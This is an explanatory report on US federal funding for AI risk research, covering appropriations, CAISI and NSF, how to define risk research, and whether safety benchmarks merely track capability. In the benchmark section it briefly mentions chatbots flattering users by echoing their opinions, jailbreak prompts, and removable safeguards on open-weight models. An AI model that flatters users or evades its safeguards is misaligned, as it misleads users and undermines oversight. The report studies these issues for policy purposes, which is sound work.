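# US federal funding for research on AI risks, and how legislators weigh it against deployment

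## How Congress funds AI research, and which agencies do the work

The United States government funds research on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement laboratory in the Department of Commerce, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which gives grants mostly to universities. This research covers technical work that finds, measures or reduces harm from AI systems, and studies of how to govern them. Researchers, advocacy groups and some members of Congress want the government to fund more of it. President Donald Trump's administration has put more emphasis on deploying American AI quickly, and some legislators want both more research funding and quick deployment.

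The sums are small by federal standards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the NIST unit that tests the most capable AI models, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The White House, the House, the Senate and the agency can each change the figure before the money reaches CAISI.

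### Following a dollar

The Constitution bars agencies from drawing money from the Treasury without an appropriation, a law that provides the money and names its purpose. Congress writes most appropriations for research agencies one fiscal year at a time. The fiscal year (FY) starts on 1 October and is named for the calendar year in which it ends, so FY2027 began on 1 October 2026.

To seek more money for CAISI, NIST adds it to the estimate it sends to the Department of Commerce well over a year before the money could arrive. Commerce then sends its own total to the White House Office of Management and Budget. Either Commerce or the budget office can remove the increase. Any increase they approve goes into the president's budget request, which is due by law on the first Monday in February but often comes later. The request has no legal force. The FY2027 request would cut NSF's budget by more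 than half, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations* (2026). At the end of April 2026, its main table still had no figures for the Senate bill, the House bill or the final law.

The House and Senate Appropriations Committees provide the money. Each has twelve subcommittees, and each subcommittee writes one annual bill. The Commerce, Justice, Science bill funds NIST, NSF and the White House science office, while another bill funds the Department of Energy. Early in the process, the full committee gives each subcommittee a spending ceiling, so extra money for CAISI generally has to come from something else in the same bill, such as the FBI, federal prisons, NASA, the census or weather forecasting. The Department of Justice alone received $37.1 billion of the $82.6 billion in the FY2026 act. A legislator who votes against more money for CAISI may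 be protecting another program, such as federal prisons, so these votes are poor evidence of what legislators think about AI.

Congress provides money by account, and CAISI has no account of its own. Its money comes from NIST's laboratory account, Scientific and Technical Research and Services, which held about $1.2 billion in FY2026. House and Senate negotiators steer parts of that sum to particular programmes through an explanatory statement published alongside the final bill. In that statement, "up to $10 million" sets a ceiling and allows the agency to spend nothing, while "not less than $10 million" sets a floor.

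These lines are not law unless the act itself adopts the statement. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993) the Supreme Court held that an agency may divide a lump sum as it chooses within the limits of the statute. Agencies mostly follow the statement anyway, because the same committees will write next year's bill and the appropriations acts require agencies to notify them before moving larger amounts between programmes. The extra money for CAISI therefore probably depends on a line in the statement that no court would enforce.

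Both chambers must then pass the same text and the president must sign it. The bills are usually late. If they aren't law by 1 October, Congress can adopt a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that ordinarily lets agencies keep spending at the previous year's rate but forbids them to start anything new, apart from exceptions that Congress writes in. This is harder on a young programme whose supporters have just won it an increase than on an established laboratory, because the increase and the hiring have to wait. In FY2025, Congress never finished the regular bills and put the whole government on a continuing resolution until September. The resolution had no new explanatory statement, so NIST had no new directions for dividing its account.

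If Congress passes neither regular appropriations nor a stopgap, agencies without money must close most of their operations. This happened at the start of FY2026, when the government shut down on 1 October 2025. It reopened on 12 November under a continuing resolution, and Trump signed the act that funds NIST and NSF on 23 January 2026, almost a third of the way through the fiscal year.

Once the bill is law, the Office of Management and Budget releases the money in portions, and the agency commits it by hiring someone, signing a contract or awarding a grant. Budget officials call the commitment an obligation and the later payment an outlay. CAISI might spend its money on salaries or computing time within months. NSF funding takes longer because researchers send in proposals, outside experts review them, and a winning project may run for three to five years. Money that Congress provided in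 January 2026 could be paying a doctoral student in 2029, so an increase for university research does little for a regulator who needs an answer this year.

Money can go unspent even after Congress appropriates it. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president who does not want to spend an appropriation must ask Congress to cancel it, and may withhold the money for 45 days of congressional session while Congress considers the request. In August 2025, the administration sent such a request for about $4.9 billion in foreign aid so late in the fiscal year that the money could expire before the 45 days ran out.

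### Why an authorized sum may never arrive

AI bills often include large dollar figures, most of which are authorizations. An authorization law creates or continues a programme and may cap its funding, but it does not provide the money. That requires an appropriations law, which a different committee writes. In the House, the Science, Space, and Technology Committee handles authorizations for NIST and NSF, while the Appropriations Committee decides how much they receive. The Science Committee can approve a generous figure without taking money from other agencies, but the Appropriations Committee must weigh that funding against the needs of agencies such as the FBI. It does not have to provide the full authorized amount.

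Congress can appropriate far less than it authorizes. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized about $15.6 billion for NSF in FY2024, but Congress appropriated about $9.1 billion.

CAISI is the reverse case, with money but no authorization. The executive branch created it, and Congress has funded it through NIST's general research account without passing a law that establishes it. A June 2026 discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would write the centre into law and authorize $100 million a year for FY2027 to FY2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Because authorization doesn't itself provide money, CAISI's budget could stay at $10 million even if Congress passed the draft unchanged.

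Authorization also makes a programme's funding safer. House rules forbid appropriations for programmes that no law has authorized, and although the House routinely waives the rule, a member can still try to invoke it. A statute also fixes an office's purpose. Without one, a Commerce Secretary can rename CAISI, give it other work or close it, with no vote in Congress. CAISI has already been renamed and given other work.

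### What each agency does

Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. The agency keeps official time, sells reference materials that laboratories use to check their instruments, and studies how to measure things so that different people get the same answer. The Congressional Research Service says its purpose is to promote innovation and industrial competitiveness through "measurement science, standards, and technology". NIST's AI work is similar. Its *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page that the agency updated in September 2026, lists research, testing, guidelines and the spread of good practice.

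NIST is not a regulator, though people often take it for one. It cannot license an AI model, fine a developer or order a product off the market. The Associated Press story compares AI testing with the work of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and then prescribes safety standards for vehicles. NIST can test an AI model if a company provides it, but it cannot prescribe binding standards. Its standards are voluntary, although a contract, a court or a later law may give them force by referring to them.

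Two parts of NIST share the AI work. In *NIST Artificial Intelligence Update*, a March 2026 slide deck for its outside advisory committee, NIST (2026) assigned CAISI to evaluate leading American and foreign models, especially for abilities that bear on national security, such as hacking or work with dangerous chemicals and pathogens. The older Information Technology Laboratory studies how to measure whether an AI system is trustworthy and helps write technical standards. The roles overlap, since CAISI also publishes guidelines for running evaluations.

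The National Science Foundation (NSF), an independent federal agency, funds proposals from scientists, engineers and educators across the country, according to *Super Intelligence*, its page on AI. It calls itself a major federal funder of AI research, and it is a primary source of federal money for American universities in every science outside medicine. NSF can invite proposals on AI risk, but it cannot dictate what the research finds. It houses the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power and data that they could not afford alone.

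The Department of Energy has very large computers and nuclear weapons experts, which the other two mostly lack. It owns seventeen national laboratories. Most of its AI effort goes into using AI for science. *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, on the government website SI.gov, describes one such programme, the Genesis Mission, which dates from November 2025 and brings together fifteen federal agencies, companies, universities and the department's laboratories. Little of this is research on risk. The department does, however, sit on the task force through which CAISI coordinates national security tests of AI models, along with the Department of Homeland Security, the National Security Agency, the Pentagon and the National Institutes of Health.

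The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, directed by Michael Kratsios, advises the president and coordinates science policy across the agencies. It has a budget of a few million dollars and funds almost no research itself, but it influences how much research funding the president requests from Congress and which topics the agencies prioritize.

### From the 2020 act to CAISI

Congress gave these agencies their AI duties in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill, over Trump's veto. The act set up a unit in the White House science office to coordinate federal AI research, created an advisory committee of outside experts, and gave NSF and the Department of Energy research programmes. It required NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which NIST published in January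 2023. It also authorized $64 million for NIST's AI work in FY2021, rising to about $94 million in FY2025. Those authorizations have since expired, but the work continues, as often happens.

Federal law still uses the act's definition of AI. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, the term covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives people have set. This includes spam filters as well as the most capable chatbots, so funding "for AI research" may have very little to do with the systems that worry people most.

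The Biden administration created the office that became CAISI later, without a statute. It announced the office as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, placed it inside NIST and named its first director in February 2024. In a strategy document that May, the Institute set goals of advancing the science of AI safety, spreading good practice and supporting coordination between institutions. In August 2024, two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, voluntarily agreed to let it test their new models before and after release.

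In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick converted the Institute into CAISI. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that innovators would no longer be limited by such standards. This is hard to support as a description of the Institute, which had no power to regulate anyone, but it is more useful as a guide to what the administration wanted from the new centre. The statement makes CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government for testing. CAISI's tasks are to help companies develop voluntary standards, to evaluate AI models for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, to look for hidden flaws in foreign systems, and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology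 abroad.

The word "safety" does not appear in that list of tasks, but much of the testing work carried over, including the agreements with developers and the national security task force that the Institute had set up in November 2024. The foreign regulation task is the clearest break, because the Institute had put its international effort into a network of similar bodies in other countries. By March 2026 the mission had shifted further. CAISI's first focus area in NIST's slides is to support the spread and adoption of AI throughout the US economy, so the office that looks for dangers in AI models now also has the job of promoting AI use.

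On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in official communications. The order does not use the term in its usual sense of a hypothetical intellect far beyond any human's. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), explains that the new term covers the existing legal definition of AI and that statutes, contracts and grants already in force keep their wording. Kratsios is to propose a new legal definition, which only Congress can enact. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found some agencies still using "AI" in early December.

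CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name had appeared by 12 October in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), one of several reports that autumn of closer White House control over the centre. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) also uses it, in a November request for comments on draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people do things they could not do without it. The centre remains part of NIST, and bills and budget papers from before that autumn use the name CAISI.

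## What counts as research on AI risk

The legal definition of AI is too broad to help a funding agency decide which AI research is about risk. The simplest way to decide is by purpose, counting research as AI risk research if it is meant to find, measure, explain or reduce harm from AI systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defend nearly the same definition for the field of AI safety. They object to researchers reserving the term for catastrophes that future systems might cause, and to treating the field as a branch of safety engineering. On their definition, a study of racial bias in software belongs to the same field as a study of AI-assisted bioterrorism, and a funder should compare the two on their merits.

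Other groups define the field differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, covers only technical work on "making AI more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful" and leaves out policy research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), which used an OpenAI model to sort AI papers by topic, made policy and governance a separate category. The definition affects who can apply for funding. A grant to study who should pay when an AI system injures someone would not count under the Singapore definition.

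Defining research by its purpose has an obvious weakness, which is that applicants write their own statements of purpose.

### Four kinds of work

Technical safety research explains or changes the AI system. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal computations to work out why it produced a given output. Robustness researchers try to keep a system reliable when its inputs are unusual or someone is attacking it. Alignment researchers try to make a system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) treats robustness as often necessary for safety but never sufficient, since a system can do something harmful very reliably. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe one alignment project, debate, in which two copies of a model argue about an answer in front of a person who could not check it alone. Researchers can then measure whether the debate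 helps the person pick the right answer more often.

In evaluation research, researchers design structured tests of what an AI system can do, how it fails or how it behaves, and check whether the tests work. For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models through 56 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test items with a scoring rule, and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. The project took about 1,050 hours of computing on a high-end chip. One of the researchers acknowledges two NSF grants, so this is an example of research that federal money already helps fund.

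Research on misuse and security deals with people who use AI to do harm and people who attack AI systems. The Singapore agenda proposes work on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In one such project, researchers would remove a model's knowledge of dangerous biology and then try to train the knowledge back in, to estimate how much time and money an attacker would need to undo the protection.

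Governance research gives regulators, auditors, buyers and courts the evidence they need to judge AI systems and the rules about them. It covers how to audit a developer, who should be liable for harm, what can be learned from incident reports, and which institutions do these jobs well. Its methods come from law and economics as often as from computer science. An auditing project could plant known flaws in a model, give it to several audit teams, and record which teams find the flaws. If the developer paid half of the teams and a public body paid the rest, the researchers could also see whether who paid a team changed its findings.

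### Capability research and AI for science

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) explains that safety research has a different burden of proof from capability research, which makes AI systems able to do more. Capability researchers have to show that a system can do something, and good average performance can be enough. Safety researchers have to look for the worst case, because they must show that nobody can make the system do something. A coding assistant that refuses 999 out of 1,000 requests for malware has an excellent average, but an attacker needs only the one request that succeeded.

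Using AI to do science is easier to separate from risk research, because the object of study is a protein, a material or the weather. The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is mostly work of this kind. A laboratory that uses a model to design a vaccine is doing biology, but measuring how much the same model would help a novice make a pathogen is risk research. Some work falls into both categories. The Singapore agenda includes AI tools that find and repair software flaws before attackers can exploit them, which count as risk research because of their purpose, since part of the threat comes from attackers who use AI.

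### How the House draft draws the line

Congress could settle some of this in law. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan, would add two definitions to the 2020 AI act. "AI interpretability" would mean the degree to which people can accurately understand, explain and evaluate how a model processes information and produces its outputs, including how far they can identify the causes of "unexpected, incorrect, harmful, deceptive, or unintended model behavior". "Adversarial robustness" would mean the degree to which a model can withstand "the exploitation of an AI system vulnerability" while maintaining integrity, reliability, security and privacy.

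The draft defines both interpretability and robustness as properties a model can have to varying degrees. This suits a measurement agency like NIST, but the draft gives no unit or method for measuring either. Neither definition separates risk research from capability research very well. An engineer who works out why a chatbot is bad at algebra has improved its interpretability in the draft's sense, and the chatbot will probably get better at algebra as a result. Robustness is closer to risk because its definition assumes that someone is exploiting a weakness.

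The draft mixes these properties with other aims. CAISI's first purpose would be to keep American leadership in "research, development, evaluation, adversarial robustness, and interpretability", and its second would be to speed up secure innovation and adoption. One of the centre's 27 duties is research on the "capabilities, risks, and assessment" of advanced AI, and another is to list the occupations that most need training for AI deployment. The $100 million a year that the draft authorizes for CAISI is therefore not all for risk research.

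The draft adds no definition of alignment, and it appears to contain an editing error. The duty on voluntary standards refers to "competitive robustness", which the draft never defines. The same list of duties defines "foreign adversary" but uses "foreign competitor", so someone probably replaced "adversary" with "competitor" and changed the technical term "adversarial robustness" as well. The error is easy to fix, but as written, the duty refers to a property with no agreed description or measure.

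### Hard cases

Under the House draft, CAISI would also evaluate AI systems from foreign competitors, which in practice mostly means Chinese ones. It would also examine the competitors' own adoption of AI, and the vulnerabilities or hostile activity that could follow when someone adopts a foreign system. Studying vulnerabilities is risk research by any definition, while counting how many Chinese firms use AI is economic intelligence. Testing the systems could be either, depending on whether the test compares how much Chinese and American models help with a pathogen or how well they write code.

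The draft also requires testing American models in the same way, which makes the results more informative because a flaw that every model shares is not evidence about China. Chinese open-weight models are also worth testing because, as with any open-weight model, their dangerous abilities are available to anyone who downloads them. The Singapore agenda puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the most capable closed ones and notes that users can remove their safeguards fairly easily.

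Research on political bias is harder to classify. A researcher can ask a chatbot matched questions about Democratic and Republican politicians and report how the answers differ. This measures a possible harm, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini count both bias and distortions of the democratic process as subjects for AI safety. But the measurement does not show what an unbiased answer would be. Giving both parties equally warm answers and correcting every false claim are both reasonable standards, but they conflict whenever one side has made more false claims about the subject.

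Methods that remove slant from a model can also be used to add it. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that alignment methods can serve censorship, but it opposes stopping alignment research, partly because of reported suicides among users of poorly aligned chatbots. A grant to measure slant and publish the method fits the definition of risk research, but a grant to train models toward the views of whoever is in office does not, even if the application describes the work as removing bias.

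Evaluations raise a different problem because developers use them too. The government can use a test of how well a model breaks into computer networks to judge how dangerous the model is, but the developer can also try to raise the model's score. The Singapore agenda describes a cycle in which researchers introduce benchmarks and developers improve their scores, game the benchmarks and eventually exhaust them. This is a poor reason to refuse funding, since a developer who learns of a weakness can also repair it. A test still counts as risk research if somebody will use it to make a decision about harm, such as whether to release the model. Keeping some test items secret makes it harder to train for the score.

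The most disputed case is training from human feedback. People choose which of two answers from a model they prefer. A second model learns to predict these choices, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. Paul Christiano, who worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017, saw it as a basic step toward supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. It later helped make ChatGPT pleasant enough for the general public to use.

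How much credit or blame the method deserves is unclear. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, an online exchange soon after ChatGPT's release, a critic attributed most of the product's success to human feedback and estimated that ChatGPT had brought about $10 billion of extra investment into AI. Christiano replied that the chat format and easy public access mattered more, and that training on good example conversations would have worked about as well. Their views moved closer during the exchange, and Christiano accepted that $10 billion was plausible as a share of the $200 billion to $500 billion that the critic thought was going into AI. Neither could check how far the release had brought forward AI as capable as people at most cognitive work, but Christiano guessed one to four weeks and the critic guessed 8 to 16.

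This work was intended as risk research, but much of it turned out to be capability research. It makes more sense to classify projects individually. A study of why people reward answers that look right but are wrong addresses a known failure of the method, though companies could also use its findings. A study of how to make more people prefer one chatbot to another is product development, even if the researchers call it risk research.

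### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to replace arguments of this kind with measurement. The title is their word for presenting gains in general ability as gains in safety. They suspected that many safety benchmarks made this easy, because a more capable model would score better on them without any safety work.

They took the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions, and put each test on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests along which the models differed most. That combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and each model's position along it became its capability score. They oriented every safety score so that higher meant safer, ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark,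 and computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 100% if the rankings match exactly, zero if they are unrelated and −100% if one reverses the other.

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. These are some of their results for chat models:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
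|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in research on supervising stronger models | 77.7% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that try to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are missing | −37.3% |
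| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

"Safetywashing" concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks it examined mostly tracked general ability. The MT-Bench result matters for training on human feedback, because if people prefer smarter answers, a model "aligned" to their preferences will tend to be smarter. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, poses a similar problem for research on using debate to supervise powerful AI. A team could report progress in supervision when it had actually made the model better at science questions.

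The "around half" figure depends on the paper's choice of benchmarks, which left out fields without established ones, such as the detection of hidden backdoors. A property that correlates highly with capability can still be important, but the correlation suggests that the problem will shrink as developers build more capable models, so extra safety research may add little. The negative correlations are more worrying because they come from problems that got worse with capability.

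Later work supports the suspicion but makes the single number look less reliable. Desai and colleagues found that rankings on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour matched capability rankings more closely than they matched one another. The results held for models from before and after October 2024. They also found that safety benchmarks with the same label often differ in which models they rank as safer, which a correlation with capability cannot reveal. A test's format predicted how similar the rankings would be better than its subject did. For example, two benchmarks that both used an AI model as the grader tended to rank models alike even if one was supposed to measure refusal and the other reasoning.

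BBQ results depend heavily on the scoring. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 76.8% for the version in which the passage supplies the answer, and −37.3% for the ambiguous version. They complained that developers still reported the first as a safety result. Two years later, Desai and colleagues found that BBQ's accuracy score, which is often the only bias result in a commercial model release, behaves more like a reasoning test than a bias test. In one item, Maria and John go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

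*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that take actions as well as answer questions. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and decides whether each record is unsafe. The headline score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" without reading the records catches every unsafe one and is correct 52.7% of the time. Its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models.

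The same audit shows that capability correlations based on a handful of models are very unreliable. The correlation between general knowledge and the ability to recognize harmless records was 0.85 across the first nine models but fell to 0.16 across twenty. Two of the benchmarks appeared to trade off against each other, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the trade-off disappeared when the sample grew to eighteen.

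Even a benchmark that passes all these checks may be a poor guide to real-world harm. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% tested only for risks that researchers had already defined. For 79%, the main result was a pass or fail rate, which counts a rude reply and a usable weapon recipe as equal failures unless someone adds a measure of severity.

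### What a funder can check

Ren and colleagues point out that researchers have an incentive to describe capability work as safety work when a grantmaker funds safety. Reviewers cannot verify motives, but they can check whether a proposal names a particular failure and someone who would act on the result. They have to rely mostly on this check for governance research, because a study of liability, for example, has no benchmark score. An applicant who cannot name a regulator, auditor, buyer or court that would use the findings probably does not yet have a governance question.

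For technical work, a reviewer can ask whether the problem would mostly go away if developers trained a more capable model. If so, the grant would fund progress that was coming anyway. The experiment should also compare the same model with and without the new method, and report general ability as well as safety. If the method improves both equally, it is hard to call the work safety research. Ren and colleagues found that researchers tend to drop such controls when they are only a norm of the field, but a funder can require them in the terms of the grant.

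A proposal for a new benchmark should include its correlation with capability across a few dozen models, the score a trivial strategy would get, and a comparison with existing benchmarks for the same property. The comparison is now fairly easy because Desai and colleagues published their models' outputs and scores. For alignment work, *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) recommends that papers include a short assessment of whether the technique would help malicious or irresponsible people. A funder could ask for this assessment before paying.

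*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a stricter rule: a fund would pay only for projects whose measured correlation with capability stays below a set threshold. This would exclude some capability work presented as risk research. It would be a bad rule on its own, because a benchmark that produced random numbers would have a correlation near zero and pass. Applicants would also learn to pick the benchmark that gave them the lowest correlation, so the reviewer should choose it instead.

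## The argument that the public should pay

In a letter dated 21 April 2026, twenty-six organizations asked the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee, and of the subcommittee that funds NIST, for more money for the agency's AI work. The first signer listed is the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026). According to the letter, NIST gets $55 million a year for AI research and measurement, including $10 million for CAISI. The letter does not say by how much Congress should raise either amount.

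The signers include safety organizations such as FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, two large research universities (Carnegie Mellon and UC Berkeley), the think tank Third Way, a trade association for software companies, and Workday, which sells business software. No leading AI developer signed in its own name. Some signers could benefit directly, since universities rely partly on federal grants and another signer, Trustible, sells software for AI governance.

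Most of the letter is about American competitiveness and public trust in AI. The signers call technical standards and objective evaluation methods "prerequisites for an effective federal AI governance framework", but they do not explain why companies would not pay for such work themselves. An earlier appeal from scientists, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), was more openly about danger. In it, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues estimated that 1% to 3% of AI publications were on safety, and they asked companies and public funders to spend a much larger share of their research budgets on safety research.

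The case for public money in particular comes from economics. It needs five premises:

1. Knowledge about AI risk is largely a public good, which means that one person can use it without using it up and that others are hard to exclude.
2. Developers bear only part of the harm from their systems and compete on speed, so they produce and publish too little of this knowledge.
3. Public funding adds research and does not merely replace private money.
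4. Public bodies and universities can do useful work on the subject.
5. The results would change somebody's decisions.

Premises 1 and 2 imply only that companies do too little of this research. Whether the government would improve matters depends on the other three premises.

### Knowledge that is free to share

Richard Nelson's *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) pointed out that basic research often produces benefits in fields where its sponsor has no business, so the sponsor collects only part of them. Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) gave three reasons to expect too little research from private firms. First, research is risky, and insuring a firm against failure would weaken its incentive to succeed. Second, a firm can't stop others from using much of what it discovers. Third, a discovery costs no more to use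 a thousand times than to use once.

The last reason is a problem even when a firm can charge for its discovery. Suppose a company spends $5 million developing a reliable test of whether a chatbot helps novices make a pathogen. Letting one more laboratory use the test costs almost nothing, so the ideal price is zero, but then the company never recovers its $5 million. If it charges $500,000, some laboratories will go without a test that society could have given them for free.

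Arrow also pointed out that buyers cannot tell what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and then they have no reason to pay. Someone who has found a way around a chatbot's safeguards can hardly prove it to the developer without showing how it works. Software companies deal with this by promising rewards to people who report flaws, which works when the flaw is in one company's product. Nobody offers a reward for a finding that helps everyone a little, such as the discovery that two popular bias tests measure different things.

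Plenty of knowledge about AI risk is a private good, however. A hospital that wants to know how a diagnostic system performs on its own patients can hire an auditor and keep the report. Developers buy similar services. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists the consulting firm Accenture among the company's evaluators. Other findings should stay secret, such as the exact steps for removing the safeguards from an open-weight model. The government may still have to pay for secret work, because everyone benefits from the protection it provides.

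Premise 1 is therefore a stronger argument for funding general findings and methods, such as ways to test AI models, than for funding tests of a single company's product.

Nelson later had doubts about this way of arguing. *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (Nelson, 2006) defends most of his early paper but criticizes economists who explain public research as a response to "market failure". They explain what universities do by pointing to what companies do badly, which leaves out how universities work. The same mistake is easy to make with AI. The faults of OpenAI or Anthropic are poor evidence of what a federal agency would do with an extra $50 million.

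### What developers leave undone

Suppose a new safety method costs $10 million to develop and would reduce the expected harm from AI systems by $200 million. A developer that bears 3% of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, would save $6 million. It will not pay for the method, even though society would be $190 million better off.

More generally, if a developer bears a share *s* of the harm, it profits from research that costs *C* and prevents harm worth *H* only when *sH* is greater than *C*. Society benefits whenever *H* is greater than *C*. A developer that bears 3% of the harm would turn down projects that prevent up to 33 times as much harm as they cost.

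Nobody knows the real share, and it must vary a great deal. It is probably high when a chatbot insults customers, because they can leave, but it is low when a model helps someone start an epidemic, because the damage could exceed everything the developer owns. So Premise 2 is much stronger for catastrophes than for everyday failures, which companies have good commercial reasons to fix.

Congress could also raise the developer's share by making companies liable for more of the harm. For ordinary injuries this may be cheaper than funding research, but a company cannot pay more in damages than it is worth.

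Developers could also share the cost. Five developers with a 3% share each would together save $30 million, enough to pay for the $10 million method. Each would rather let the other four pay, but five companies can negotiate an agreement, while millions of consumers cannot. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 partly to support shared safety research. Cost sharing weakens the case for public funding of research on problems that all developers share and want to solve, but it does little to fund research that might show that none of them should release a product.

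Competition on speed adds to the problem, since a developer that tests for another three months may lose customers to one that doesn't. People disagree about how much the leading companies sacrifice for safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes an exchange between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. Amodei listed steps that had cost Anthropic money, such as strict biological safeguards, a delay to its Mythos model, and support for a California safety law. Calvin pointed instead to actions that included deals for $500 billion of computing power and a new version of the company's safety policy that dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop.

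Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees that the safety measures were expensive, although he thinks other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases. Amodei's defence also supports part of premise 2. He argues that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry much more effectively if it stays at the frontier, so even a developer that wants to be careful has to keep up with the others.

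An argument in Nelson's 1959 paper implies that public funding can be justified even though the leading laboratories already employ many safety researchers. A company that wants to maximize profit hires researchers until the last one brings in about as much as she costs. If her work also benefits people outside the company, one more researcher would be worth more to society than her salary. On this reasoning, a large safety team at Anthropic is evidence that the country should spend more on safety research. Nelson admitted that the argument was not conclusive, because research isn't all of one kind and an extra dollar at a university may not buy the same thing as an extra dollar at a company.

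Premise 2 is also about what developers publish. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, studied how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. Anthropic gave METR extensive access and then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This closely matches Arrow's theory that information is often worth more to a firm if its competitors can't have it. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but not most of the reasons for them.

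### Does public money add research?

A government grant crowds out private money and buys nothing new if it pays for work that a company or donor would have funded anyway. Some sceptics think this is common. Terence Kealey's *The Economic Laws of Scientific Research* (1996) holds that science would do better without government support, though a critical review in Issues in Science and Technology, *A Science Funding Contrarian*, describes his historical reading as wide but selective. The Cato Institute (2020) attributes government funding of science in Britain and the United States to war. On its account, Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, argued for peacetime funding in 1945 because he feared losing the scientists he had recruited. Bush may well have had this motive, but it has no bearing on whether his argument was right.

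A more useful approach is to look at what happens to private research when public funding changes. But governments tend to fund promising fields, where private spending would have grown anyway, so economists look for funding changes unrelated to how promising the research is.

In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (2019), Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen used changes in military spending to estimate how government-funded research affects private research. Defence budgets rise and fall with wars and politics, and so does research funding for particular industries. Across industries in wealthy countries, a 10% increase in government-funded research led to an increase of about 5% in research that companies paid for themselves.

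*Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (2019), by Pierre Azoulay and colleagues, found that an extra $10 million for an area of medical research led to between two and three more patents by private companies. The study relied on quirks in the rules of the National Institutes of Health that give some research areas more money than others whose applications scored about as well. ITIF, a think tank that favours federal research funding, reports in *Five free market myths about increasing federal research funding* (2021) that a broader review, a World Bank working paper, found that public money generally encourages firms to invest more in research.

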